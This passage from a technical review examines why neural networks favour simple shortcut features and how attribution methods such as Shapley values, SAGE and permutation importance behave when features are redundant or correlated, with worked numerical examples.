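*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) estimates availability in realistic data using the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one example changes the network's output on another. A feature is highly available if training on one example strongly affects the output on others with the same value of the feature. In the linear model with B = 10A, B contributes 100 times as much as A to the kernel, the same ratio as their contributions to the output after training from zero. This score requires access to the network, so it isn't model-free, but it measures availability, which mutual information doesn't.

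### Which cues win when all are equally predictive?

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) compared familiar visual features using pictures of simple objects that varied in colour, shape, size and orientation. In the training set, these cues always changed together. For example, every object in the first of three classes might be a small red square. Each cue then determines the label, so each has a symmetrical uncertainty of 1.

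They tested the networks on objects that combined the cues in every possible way, such as a small blue triangle. A network that uses only colour will be right 100% of the time when colour defines the correct answer and 33.3% of the time when another cue does.

Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of network, each from ten random starting points. All three relied far more on colour than on any other cue, with nearly 100% accuracy on colour. The fully connected network and the vision transformer had chance accuracy on the other cues. ResNet20, a convolutional network, also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in decreasing order. When they left colour out of the set of predictive cues, the networks relied most on size.

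They repeated the experiment with photographs of faces, using age, gender and ethnicity as cues for two classes. Networks generally favoured ethnicity, followed by gender and then age, although ethnicity was no more informative than the other cues. A developer who compared only how informative the cues were would have missed this preference. No cue dominated, and none of the three explained the networks' perfect accuracy on faces where the cues agreed, so the networks were probably also using something unlabelled.

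The order of preference was nearly the same for every starting point, whereas for the near-duplicate cell measurements it often changed from one network to the next. An analyst can therefore sometimes predict which of two redundant features a network will favour if the features differ enough in form, but only by knowing how networks learn.

Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference by how many solutions use each cue. They find that networks using a preferred cue take up much more of the space of possible weights than networks using an avoided one, and that the loss around them is flatter. They relate this to the cues' complexity, the length of each cue's shortest description. Gradient descent may not be needed for the effect, since *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* cites work in which other training methods also favoured simple solutions.

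### How extreme is the preference?

Whether a network uses only the simplest feature, as in Shah and colleagues' experiments, depends partly on the optimizer. Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on data in which one class forms two clusters, above and below the horizontal axis, and the other forms a single cluster on the axis. The horizontal position is an easy linear feature, and the vertical position resembles a 3-slab. Plain gradient descent produced a straight vertical boundary that used only the horizontal position, while Adam produced a bent boundary that used both features and was closer to the best possible boundary.

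They prove this for a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. The vertical position has a weak but consistent effect on a hidden unit that already leans up or down, so plain gradient descent takes small steps for the weight on vertical position. The simplified Adam takes steps of the same size for the weights on both positions. Equal step sizes are also why the rescaled copy's advantage fell from 100 to 10.

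Adam also did better than stochastic gradient descent on six benchmarks with misleading features, including a version of the stacked digits and photographs. But Adam doesn't remove the bias. Shah and colleagues report that their networks behaved similarly under several optimizers.

The activation function also affects which features a network uses. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) trained networks on collages of digits and photographs and searched for activation functions that would favour one or the other. Changing only this function changed how much the networks relied on each, so gradient descent alone doesn't determine which features they use. With enough training steps, however, the networks still ended up relying mainly on the simple features.

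A network can also use a simple feature and a complex one in sequence. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) combined digits with photographs of cars, trucks, cats and dogs. One digit appeared only with cars and cats, and another only with trucks and dogs. The label was the object in the photograph, so the digit narrowed the answer to two classes, and only the photograph could distinguish between them.

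Du then tested the network on every combination. When the digit was 1, which had appeared with cars and cats in training, the network predicted "car" or "cat" 99.73% of the time. It labeled 99% of the dogs with that digit as cats. Its overall accuracy was 49.24%, but it distinguished animals from vehicles 96.83% of the time. The network had therefore used the photograph to distinguish animals from vehicles, which it could not do from the digit.

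The digit's conditional score is zero in this dataset, because someone who knows the object in the photograph learns nothing more about the class from the digit. The network still relied on the digit for half of the 2 bits needed to identify one of four equally common classes.

Du also retrained only the network's last layer, on data without the misleading link between digit and class. Accuracy rose to 68.12%, compared with 87.75% for a network trained on the photographs alone. The earlier layers had therefore kept some information that helps tell cars from trucks and cats from dogs, which the original output did not use. This is evidence against the idea that simple features completely prevent a network from learning complex ones. However, a network relies on information in a hidden layer only if that information affects its output.

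In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tries to make networks learn more of the features they normally neglect. He trained models in successive rounds with a constrained form of gradient descent. The middle layers of models from later rounds contained more information about the photographs than those of models from early rounds. Related methods for encouraging diverse features in language models did no better than combining ordinary models trained from different random starts.

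### More data can change the choice

Shah and colleagues' networks kept using a simple feature that was wrong 5% of the time. A theory from March 2026 treats such a choice as a matter of how much data the network has. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare training to finding the shortest description of the labels in a dataset. The description has two parts: the model itself, and the corrections needed where its predictions are uncertain or wrong. For $N$ examples, the total length in bits is

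$$\text{length} = L + N\ell,$$

where $L$ is the length of the model's description and $\ell$ is its average log loss per example. A simple model has a small $L$, and an accurate one has a small $\ell$. The model's description is a fixed cost, while the corrections grow with the dataset. The complex model becomes the cheaper choice when the number of examples exceeds

$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{\ell_{\text{simple}} - \ell_{\text{complex}}}.$$

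Suppose a picture's colour matches the label 75% of the time and its shape always does. Encoding the label then takes 0.811 bits per example using colour and none using shape. If the shape model takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the colour model, the switch from colour to shape should come at about 1,230 examples. If colour matched the label 90% of the time, the switch should come at about 2,130.

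If both features are perfect, the denominator is zero and the simple model is shorter for any amount of data, which agrees with Shah and colleagues' first experiment. For their noisy linear feature, the formula predicts that the networks would switch to the slabs given enough data. But using the simple feature adds only 0.1 bits per example, so it would take 10,000 examples to offset a 1,000-bit difference in description length between the models.

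#### Testing the switch

Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to say whether coloured handwritten digits were 5 or higher. To estimate each model's description length, they trained networks on growing samples in which only one feature was informative, and added up the extra loss on new examples before learning was complete. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. They then trained networks on all the features together, used permutation importance to measure reliance, and compared these networks' switching points with the predicted ones.

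In one experiment, colour matched the label 75% of the time and the digit's shape determined it exactly. Networks trained on few examples relied on colour, while those trained on more relied on shape. The mutual information with the label is 0.189 bits for colour and 1 bit for shape regardless of training set size, so a relevance score would have been a good guide to which feature the networks used only when they were trained on larger samples.

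In another experiment, more data made the relevance scores a worse guide. The digit's shape predicted the label correctly 85% of the time, which gives it 0.390 bits of information about the label. Red meant "5 or higher" in half of the pictures and "below 5" in the other half, and a watermark, a column of pixels at the edge, indicated which rule applied. To use the watermark, a network had to learn 50 random patterns for each rule. Neither the colour nor the watermark alone carries any information about the label, but together they determine it, as in the exclusive-or example.

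With moderate amounts of data, the networks relied on shape, the only feature with a relevance score above zero. With more data, they switched to a solution that used the watermark. Marty and colleagues point out that a smaller training set can therefore keep a network from learning complex cues that would fail elsewhere.

Across experiments with different noise levels and numbers of watermark patterns, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched to shape earlier when colour was less reliable, as the formula predicts. However, they switched gradually and used both features near the switching point. The theory predicts a sudden switch because it considers only models that use one type of feature at a time.

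This is good evidence for the theory, but only within a narrow setting, since all the networks had two hidden layers of 256 units and worked on small artificial images. The predictions also come from networks of the same kind as those being predicted, so the experiments show that how quickly a network learns each feature separately is a good guide to which one it will use when it has both. An analyst with only a table of relevance scores doesn't know these learning speeds, and estimating them took Marty and colleagues many training runs.

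The theory doesn't predict whether a network will use feature A or its exact copy B. A model that uses A has the same description length and the same loss as one that uses B, so $N^*$ is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

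## Do attribution methods give the right answer when features are redundant?

When A and B are copies, an attribution method can show which one a network uses only if it changes one copy and leaves the other alone. Gradients and marginal Shapley values do this, while conditional Shapley values and leave-one-out retraining treat A and B alike whatever the network does. But changing only one copy produces inputs that never occur in the data, and training doesn't determine how the network behaves on those. Researchers disagree about whether it is worse to use such inputs or to miss which copy the network uses, partly because they want attributions for different purposes.

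### Several answers about one network

The network with weights of 2.197 on A, 0 on B and 1.386 on C, with the features coded as +1 or −1, predicts Y as well as possible and ignores B. When all three features are +1, its output is a log-odds of about 3.58. Its average output is zero, so the Shapley values for this prediction must add up to about 3.58.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the log-odds | 2.197 | 0 | 1.386 |
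| Marginal Shapley values (log-odds) | 2.197 | 0 | 1.386 |
| Conditional Shapley values (log-odds) | 1.145 | 1.145 | 1.294 |
| Leave-one-out retraining (bits) | 0 | 0 | 0.105 |
| SAGE values, conditional (bits) | 0.237 | 0.237 | 0.163 |
| SAGE values, marginal (bits) | 0.475 | 0 | 0.161 |

The gradient of a linear function is its weights. Chen and colleagues show that for a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its weight times its difference from its average, $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$. Here each feature is 1 and its average is 0, so the Shapley values are also the weights.

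The two kinds of Shapley value differ in how they define the model's output when only a set $S$ of features is known:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S].$$

The marginal version draws the unknown features, $X_{\bar S}$, independently of the known ones. The conditional version averages only over examples in which the known features have the given values.

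If we know only that B is +1, then A must also be +1, and C is +1 in 74% of such examples, so C averages 0.48. The conditional output is 2.197 + 0.48 × 1.386 = 2.863, although the network never reads B. If we know only that C is +1, A averages 0.48 and the conditional output is 1.386 + 0.48 × 2.197 = 2.441.

There are six orders in which to add the three features. A comes first in two of them and adds 2.863. In the order C, A, B it adds 3.584 − 2.441 = 1.143. In the remaining three orders B is already known, so A adds nothing. A's conditional Shapley value is therefore

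$$\tfrac{2}{6}(2.863) + \tfrac{1}{6}(1.143) = 1.145.$$

The calculation for B is identical, because knowing B is the same as knowing A. Splitting the credit also ranks both copies below C, even though C has a smaller weight than A.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) describes a model that outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, an exact copy of $x_1$. When both features are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. Conditional Shapley values assign 0.25 to each feature, while marginal Shapley values assign 0.5 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$.

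As the body mass index example showed, an unused feature doesn't have to be an exact copy to get credit. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out the conditional values for a linear model with two standardized features whose correlation is $\rho$. If the weight on $X_1$ is zero, its value is still

$$\phi_1 = \frac{\rho}{2}\,\beta_2\,x_1.$$

A and C have a correlation of 0.48. If a network used only A, with a weight of 2.197, then C would get an attribution of 0.24 × 2.197 = 0.527 whenever C was +1.

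Leave-one-out retraining fails in the opposite direction, crediting neither copy, because the new network can always use the remaining one. Only deleting C raises the best possible log loss. The increase from deleting each feature equals that feature's conditional information score, so for an optimal network, retraining adds nothing to the model-free score.

*Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) points out that when two features are exact copies, both have a leave-one-out score of zero, whatever their coefficients. It also gives an example in which the two features have no linear correlation. Let $X_2$ be distributed symmetrically around zero and let $X_1 = X_2^2$. If the outcome depends only on $X_1$, the leave-one-out score of $X_1$ is zero, because a model retrained without $X_1$ can square $X_2$. The score of $X_2$ is also zero, because the outcome doesn't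 depend on it. An analyst who trusted these scores would conclude that neither feature matters, and a table of correlations would not reveal the mistake.

### SAGE values when a copy is present

For an optimal network with conditional filling-in, SAGE values divide up the features' mutual information with the label, as explained earlier. The gains are 0.531 bits for A, B or both, 0.278 for C, and 0.636 for C with at least one copy. So

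$$\phi_A = \phi_B = \tfrac{2}{6}(0.531) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.636 - 0.278) = 0.237,$$

$$\phi_C = \tfrac{2}{6}(0.278) + \tfrac{4}{6}(0.636 - 0.531) = 0.163.$$

The three numbers add up to 0.636, apart from rounding. The calculation doesn't depend on the network's weights, so a network that used B and ignored A would get the same numbers.

Without B in the table, the SAGE values were 0.444 for A and 0.191 for C. Adding B, a copy of A, nearly halves A's value. It also lowers C's value, because C is less likely to come before both A and B in the order than before A alone. With $k$ identical columns, C's value is 0.105 + 0.173/($k$ + 1) and the identical columns share the rest equally. With four, each gets 0.124 bits and C gets 0.140, so the best predictor ranks below the weaker one only because it is duplicated.

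### What each kind of method can detect

The four optimal networks in the earlier table have weights on A and B of (2.197, 0), (1.099, 1.099), (0, 2.197) and (10, −7.803). For the example with every feature at +1, the marginal Shapley values of A and B equal these weights, but the conditional Shapley values are 1.145 for both features in all four networks.

This holds for any network. The conditional version of $v(S)$ averages outputs over examples that can occur, and the four networks have the same output on all of those. Any method that uses only such outputs can't tell the networks apart, even though it has access to them, and so has the same limitation as symmetrical uncertainty. Whether a network uses A and ignores B depends on what it would do if A and B differed, so a method can't test this without inputs where they differ.

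Marginal methods include inputs where the two copies, A and B, differ. Computing marginal Shapley values for three features requires the average output for eight sets of known features. For the four sets that contain exactly one of the copies, A and B disagree in half of the inputs. On real data, the network with weights of 10 and −7.803 never gives either label a probability above 0.973. When A is +1 and B is −1, these two features alone contribute a log-odds of 17.8, which would give the other label a probability of about one in 50 million. The marginal values correctly describe the function this network computes, but that function includes its behavior on inputs that never occur in real data.

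Gradients have the same property, although they need no artificial inputs. The partial derivative for A measures how the output would change if A increased slightly and B did not. If A and B were continuous copies of each other, the data would determine only the sum of the two derivatives, which is how the output changes when both increase together. The starting weights and the optimizer would determine how that sum is divided between A and B.

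This division matters mainly when the copies can differ. If a program computes one column from the other just before the network runs, which one the network reads makes almost no practical difference. If the columns come from separate databases, one could be out of date or fail, and the division determines which failure would change the predictions.

### The argument over Shapley values

The dispute began with SHAP, a popular method and software package for computing Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee proposed it in 2017 and defined it with conditional expectations. Because these are difficult to compute, they approximated them with marginal expectations, which is exact if the features are independent. Aas, Jullum and Løland treated the difference between the two as an approximation error and tried to reduce it. Their method, as Chen and colleagues describe it, draws the missing features conditional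 on the known ones, using a multivariate normal distribution, a more flexible version called a Gaussian copula, or the observed data.

Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP's approximation was right and its definition was wrong. They distinguish the features of an object in the world from the numbers that someone enters into an algorithm. A borrower's age and income may be related in all sorts of ways. But the algorithm's output depends only on the numbers it receives, and we can change one of those without changing the rest. In the notation of causal inference, where $do$ means setting a variable from outside, this gives

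$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],$$

which is the marginal definition. The argument requires no knowledge of how age and income affect each other.

They also explain why conditional Shapley values give credit to B, even though Shapley values are supposed to give zero to any feature that makes no difference. That guarantee applies to $v(S)$, not to the network $f$. Learning B changes the conditional expectation, and therefore $v(S)$, even though B has no effect on $f$.

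There are two arguments for conditional Shapley values. The first, which Chen and colleagues attribute to Frye and colleagues, is that marginal values depend on impossible inputs. The second is that giving credit to a feature the model doesn't use can be useful. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the disagreement over such credit the indirect influence debate. Some researchers want a method to detect when a feature influences the output through other features, while others find it paradoxical to credit an input that the function ignores. For example, a lender may remove ethnicity from a model that can still infer it from postcode. Conditional Shapley values can give ethnicity credit, which could alert an auditor. Chen and colleagues note that simpler tools, such as checking which inputs correlate with ethnicity, can also find such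 proxies.

The same paper finds serious problems with both conditional and marginal values. Conditional values require an additional model of how the features are related, and marginal values require evaluating the network on inputs outside its training distribution.

Rozenfeld goes further, claiming that conditional values are "fundamentally flawed" because they treat correlation as causation. He shows that with two features, they equal the average of two causal accounts, one where $X_1$ causes $X_2$ and one where $X_2$ causes $X_1$. In Janzing and colleagues' example, the first account gives all 0.5 to $x_1$ and the second gives all 0.5 to $x_2$, so each feature gets 0.25 on average. The algebra is right, but it doesn't show that conditional values are flawed. A Shapley value for two features is by definition an average over the two orders of adding the features, and Rozenfeld's causal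 accounts correspond to those orders. Conditional values can describe what learning a feature's value tells us about the output without assuming that either feature causes the other.

A third option is to use knowledge of the causal relationships between features. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out that the literature often calls marginal values "interventional" even though they ignore these relationships, and it proposes values that account for them. Suppose a database creates B by copying A, so that changing A would change B but not the reverse. If a network reads only A, then A gets all the credit. If it reads only B, the two features share the credit equally, because changing A would also change the output through B. Unlike conditional values, causal Shapley values distinguish the two networks, but the analyst has to know which feature is the copy.

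### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues, who defend both kinds of Shapley value for different purposes, compared them in two applications. In the first, they trained a logistic regression, a linear model of the log-odds, to predict which LendingClub borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking.

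This result was almost guaranteed. In a linear model, replacing a feature with its average lowers the log-odds by $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, which is the feature's marginal Shapley value. The test therefore rewards the marginal ranking by construction. It still shows what conditional values would cost a rejected applicant, who might work on improving a feature like B that the model ignores. (It also assumes that the applicant can change one feature without affecting the others, which may not be true of, say, income and debt.)

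In the second application, they used measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. They chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, so they knew which genes determined the response. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model with a penalty that tends to select one feature from a correlated group and give the others a weight of zero. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal Shapley values did at every position in the ranking, and both did better than a random list.

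Splitting credit is useful here because the lasso may have picked the wrong gene from a group, and marginal values would then assign zero to the gene that matters.

Chen and colleagues also got this benefit from marginal values by replacing the lasso with an elastic net, whose penalty spreads weight over correlated features. Marginal Shapley values for the elastic net recovered about as many genes as conditional ones for the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional values took six hours. This approach is attractive for discovery because the explanation accurately describes a model that uses both features. But it replaces the model, so it doesn't help someone audit a network that is already in use. Both applications also involve only linear models.

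Sarpong and Commey recommend that every study state which version of $v(S)$ it used. This is essential for redundant features because under the marginal definition, but not the conditional one, a Shapley value of zero for B means that the network ignores B.

### Extrapolation by permutation

Permutation importance also breaks correlations, and Hooker and Mentch advise against using it on flexible models for this reason in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019; later revised with Zhou as *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*). In their example, a model's inputs include a patient's sex and whether the patient is pregnant, so shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men.

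To measure the effect, they simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had weights of 1 and the rest had weights from 0 to 1.5. The first two features had a correlation of either 0 or 0.9, and all the others were independent. They trained random forests, neural networks with 20 hidden units and linear models on 2,000 examples, and ranked the features by permutation importance. They repeated this 50 times.

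With no correlation, the linear models, forests and neural networks all ranked the features correctly. With a correlation of 0.9, the linear models still did, but the forests and neural networks ranked the first two features above the other three that had the same weight, and often above one with a weight of 1.2. In another version, the two correlated features had weights of 0.8 and should have ranked fourth from the bottom. When the correlation was high, more data brought their average rank closer to this, but it did not fall below fifth even with 5,000 examples.

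Hooker and Mentch explain this with a forest trained on two features, of which only $x_1$ affects the outcome. The features have a correlation of 0.9, so nearly all the training examples lie near the diagonal, where both features are low or both are high. Shuffling creates points in the empty corners, such as a high $x_1$ with a low $x_2$. A tree predicts the outcome at such a point by averaging the training examples in the same final group, which can come from either end of the diagonal. The prediction therefore changes with $x_2$, which makes $x_2$ look important. Neural networks don't average examples this way, but when one correlated feature changed alone, their predictions also departed considerably from the true relationship and varied more from run to run.

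Some of the effect on the networks' rankings may simply come from chance shifts of weight between correlated features. When two features are nearly the same, weights of 1.3 and 0.7 predict almost as well as weights of 1 and 1. But permutation importance depends on the squared weights, which average 1.09 in the first case and 1 in the second, so these shifts would raise the features' average importance even in a model that extrapolated perfectly.

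Whether the inflated rankings are errors depends on the question being asked. They are wrong when judged against the rule that generated the data, as Hooker and Mentch judge them. But the networks' losses did rise that much when the features changed. That instability matters to an auditor, though the rankings would mislead a scientist studying the outcome.

They recommend alternatives such as retraining without the feature and using conditional permutation, which shuffles a feature only among examples with similar values of the other features. Both avoid extrapolation. But if A and B are exact copies, conditional permutation can never change A, so it gives A an importance of zero, as retraining does.

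The criticism has gained support since then. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) call importance methods based on unrestricted permutation flawed and propose three replacements, including a conditional form of model reliance. Cynthia Rudin co-wrote both that paper and the one by Fisher and colleagues that defined model reliance by switching a feature's values without restriction.

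### Experiments with increasing correlation

Du and colleagues simulated ten normally distributed features of which only $X_1$ affected the outcome, with a coefficient of 5. They gave $X_1$ and $X_2$ a correlation of 0.2 or 0.8 and left the other features independent. They ran 100 simulations of 2,000 examples each and estimated the scores with random forests.

The leave-one-out score of $X_1$ shrank as the correlation rose. For squared error, the paper proves that this score is the variance that remains in the best prediction once the other features are known, which here is 25(1 − $\rho^2$). The table shows this and the other exact values that the paper's set-up implies.

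| Correlation of $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Leave-one-out score of $X_1$ | Shapley value of $X_1$ | Shapley value of $X_2$ | Permutation importance of $X_1$ in the true function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 24 | 24.5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 17 | 8 | 50 |

Like conditional SAGE values, the Shapley values here divide the performance of an optimal model. The estimates from the forests followed the same pattern, with a Shapley value of at least 16 for $X_1$ at the higher correlation and a smaller but clearly positive one for $X_2$. The function that generates the outcome is the same in both rows, so a network that had learned it exactly would rely equally on $X_1$ in both and not at all on $X_2$. Only the last column reflects this, and it does so because the true function, unlike a trained forest, extrapolates perfectly. Du and colleagues propose a score that credits correlated features for the signal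 they share, but they intend it to describe the data rather than one trained model.

Fluri (2024), in *Feature Importance for Deep Neural Networks*, tested attribution methods on a neural network. The methods were best at identifying which features mattered when the inputs were almost uncorrelated, and they became considerably worse as the correlation rose. Adding irrelevant features made little difference. No method was best on every measure. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input backwards through the network, had the most predictive power in most cases but did worse on infidelity, a measure of how badly attributions predict the effect of changing the inputs. Shapley values estimated by sampling did better than DeepLIFT on more complex data. The decline with correlation fits the running example, but as in Passemiers and colleagues' benchmark, the errors may come from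 the network rather than the attributions.

The same ambiguity affects a study of real data on computer network attacks. Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection*, used a 5G network dataset with 1.2 million traffic records and 91 features, and another dataset, UDPLag, with 674,463 records and 77 features. They found 15 features in the 5G data and 30 in UDPLag that had a correlation of at least 0.95 with another feature. They removed these, retrained decision trees and small neural networks, and recomputed Shapley values and permutation importance.

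The top features in UDPLag changed for both kinds of model. For example, the minimum packet length was no longer among the neural networks' top features. In the 5G data, none of the neural networks' top features was strongly correlated with another, so none of them was removed. Subasi and colleagues conclude that correlated features are another source of inconsistent explanations.

The evidence for this is weak. Some of the change occurs because a deleted feature can't appear in the new list. The top features in UDPLag also changed when only the random seed, batch size or optimizer was different, so the study can't isolate the effect of correlation. The study's rule, as described, also removes every feature that is closely correlated with another, rather than keeping one of them. Applied to A, B and C, it would delete both copies, A and B, and keep only C. A retrained model would then have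 to rely on C, and an explanation that showed this would be correct.

Subasi and colleagues found that changing the batch size, the optimizer or the split between training and test data altered the networks' top features but changed accuracy and similar measures by no more than 0.1%. We would expect this if the data contained many interchangeable features and networks from different training runs relied on different ones. The explanations were of different networks, which may really have relied on different features. Subasi and colleagues instead consider the changing explanations a reason to give up on feature importance in this field.

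Subasi and colleagues also warn that shuffling one of two correlated features can make both look unimportant, because the model still has access to the other. Hooker and Mentch found that correlated features looked too important. Both can happen, because shuffling one of two copies hurts performance little if the network splits its weight between them, but can hurt it a great deal if the network behaves erratically where the copies disagree.

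### Nonlinear networks

In the running example, marginal Shapley values recovered the weights exactly, but only because the network's log-odds were linear in the features. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for more flexible models, SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at some basic questions about a network, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output responds to small changes in the feature at all.

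The proof uses two properties of these methods, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and its average over a reference distribution. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. With a single feature, completeness alone determines the attribution, which must be $f(x)$ minus the average of $f$. This number does not determine the slope of $f$ at $x$, because a flexible network's output can rise or fall steeply near $x$ without changing $f(x)$ or the average. The attribution can therefore be zero for a feature to which the output is very sensitive.

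This worst-case result doesn't show that attributions are usually wrong, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard tabular and image datasets. The problem exists even when no features are redundant, so choosing the marginal definition doesn't by itself make a Shapley value a reliable measure of reliance.

They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the network and then querying it repeatedly. Two queries are enough to distinguish the copies A and B. Starting with every feature at +1, changing only A to −1 lowers the log-odds by 4.394, while changing only B to −1 does not affect them.

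## How can relevance scores be corrected for redundancy and checked against the network?

Many scores handle redundant features better, but none of those described here can show whether a network uses A or its exact copy B. Most measure information about the label, which doesn't depend on the network. Some recent ones measure information about the network's output, so they can reveal that a network ignores C. They can't reveal which copy it uses, because networks that use different copies can give the same output on every real example. An analyst has to test the network on inputs where the copies differ to find out which one it uses. Relevance scores still help analysts decide which features to group and test.

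### Corrections that use only the data

Adding B to the table lowers A's conditional score to zero. Marginal contribution importance, which Catav and colleagues proposed in 2021, avoids this by taking the largest gain a feature makes to any set of other features. If mutual information measures the gain, the score is

$$\max_{S \not\ni i} I(X_i;Y\mid X_S).$$

A, B and C each add the most information when no other feature is known, so they score 0.531, 0.531 and 0.278 bits, the same as they do alone. Taking the maximum makes a difference when features interact. In the example where the label is the exclusive-or of $F_1$ and $F_2$, and $F_3$ is a copy of $F_1$, each feature scores 1 bit, although $F_1$ and $F_3$ scored zero both alone and given all the others. The drawbacks are that the number of sets to check doubles with every added feature, and that the largest of many noisy estimates is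 usually too high.

Westphal and colleagues use the same maximum in computing their separate synergy and redundancy scores. $F_1$ has no information on its own, 1 bit of synergy and 1 bit of redundancy, whereas noise has zero on all three. Their charts label each bar with the other features involved, so an analyst would see that $F_1$ is synergistic with $F_2$ and duplicates $F_3$.

Janssen and colleagues proposed ultra-marginal feature importance in 2023. It transforms the other features to remove everything that depends on the feature of interest, then measures how much information that feature adds. This replaces the search over sets. Westphal and colleagues say the method is faster and gives unrelated variables a score of zero.

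However, the scores can depend on how we remove the dependence. For example, we can make C independent of A by replacing C with a record of whether A and C agree. This record gives no information about Y on its own, but combining it with A also recovers C, so A scores the full 0.636 bits. By the same reasoning, B and C also score 0.636 bits, although C is a much weaker predictor. If we instead subtract from C its best linear prediction based on A, the remainder has a different value for each combination of A and C, so it already determines A, and every feature scores zero.

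### Transforming or reweighting the data

To account for overlap, Du and colleagues' disentangled feature importance first converts the features into new ones that are independent of each other. It then measures the importance of each new feature and passes that importance back to the original features according to how closely they are related to it.

For a linear model with normally distributed features, this gives a formula that Genizi published in 1993. Let $\Sigma$ be the correlation matrix of the features and $\beta$ the weights when every variable has a variance of 1. The new feature $j$ explains a share $c_j^2$ of the label's variance, and the original feature $l$ receives $v_l^2$:

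$$c_j^2 = \big(e_j^\top \Sigma^{1/2}\beta\big)^2, \qquad v_l^2 = \sum_j \big(\Sigma^{1/2}\big)_{jl}^2\, c_j^2.$$

Here $e_j$ selects the $j$-th entry, and the entries of $\Sigma^{1/2}$ are the correlations between new and original features. For each new feature, the squares of these correlations add up to 1, so the formula divides all the explained variance among the original features.

For the best linear predictor of Y, the formula gives A and B scores of 0.264 each and C a score of 0.173. These add up to 0.701, the share of Y's variance that a linear model can explain. Dividing the explained variance with conditional Shapley values gives similar scores, 0.270 each for A and B and 0.160 for C. Without B, the two methods agree exactly, giving A 0.490 and C 0.210. The new score's main advantage here is therefore that it takes less computation, since it requires neither a new model for every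 set of features nor an estimate of each feature's distribution given the others.

Du and colleagues aim to measure the true relationship between the features and the label, and they use a fitted model only to estimate it, though they mention auditing black-box models as a use. Even if we put a particular model's weights into their formula, the result would depend only on the sum of its weights on A and B, because multiplying by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ treats the two copies alike. Their evidence comes from their own simulations and an analysis of how HIV-1 resists antibody neutralization.

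Local sample weighting changes how the model is trained. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (Fröhlich, Durst and Behr, 2025) begins with a simulated outcome that is the sum of two signal features plus random error. The signal features have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and three noise features have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and with both signals. The noise features had the highest standard importance scores in a random forest, averaged over 1,000 simulations.

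Scoring each feature on its own leads to the same mistake, because each noise feature has a correlation of 0.80 with the outcome and each signal has only 0.75. The corresponding mutual information is 0.74 bits for a noise feature and 0.60 bits for a signal. The conditional score is correct here, because a noise feature adds no information about the outcome once both signals are known.

To decorrelate a feature $x_j$ from the others, $x_{-j}$, Fröhlich and colleagues give each training example the weight

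$$w = \frac{p(x_j)}{p(x_j\mid x_{-j})}.$$

This gives unusual combinations more weight. With only A and C in the table, examples where they agree get a weight of 0.68 and examples where they disagree get 1.92, so agreement and disagreement are equally common in the weighted data. In a neural network, the method repeatedly selects a feature, favouring those with large current gradients, and reweights a small batch of examples to decorrelate that feature from the others.

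Weighting can't separate A from an exact copy, because the two never disagree. It would still work poorly if B differed from A in 1% of examples. Those examples would get a weight of 50 and the rest about 0.5, so 1,000 rows would have an effective sample size of only about 40 by the usual formula. Fröhlich and colleagues therefore let the analyst set a minimum effective sample size, which preserves accuracy but leaves some of the correlation in place.

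In simulations with random forests and convolutional networks, weighting consistently improved the importance scores. But an auditor can't use weighting to explain an existing network, since it produces a new network that may rely on different features.

### Scores computed from the model's outputs

A group based at the University of Oslo has published several scores that relate each feature to a model's output. Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, define the correlation impact ratio of feature $j$ as

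$$\mathrm{CIR}_j = \frac12\left(1+\frac{\sum_i \tilde x_{ij}\,\tilde y_i}{\sum_i |\tilde x_{ij}\,\tilde y_i|}\right),$$

where $\tilde x_{ij}$ and $\tilde y_i$ are the feature's value and the model's output for example $i$, after subtracting the midpoint between each variable's upper and lower quartiles. The ratio is 1 if the feature and the output always move in the same direction, 0 if they always move in opposite directions, and ½ if these cases balance.

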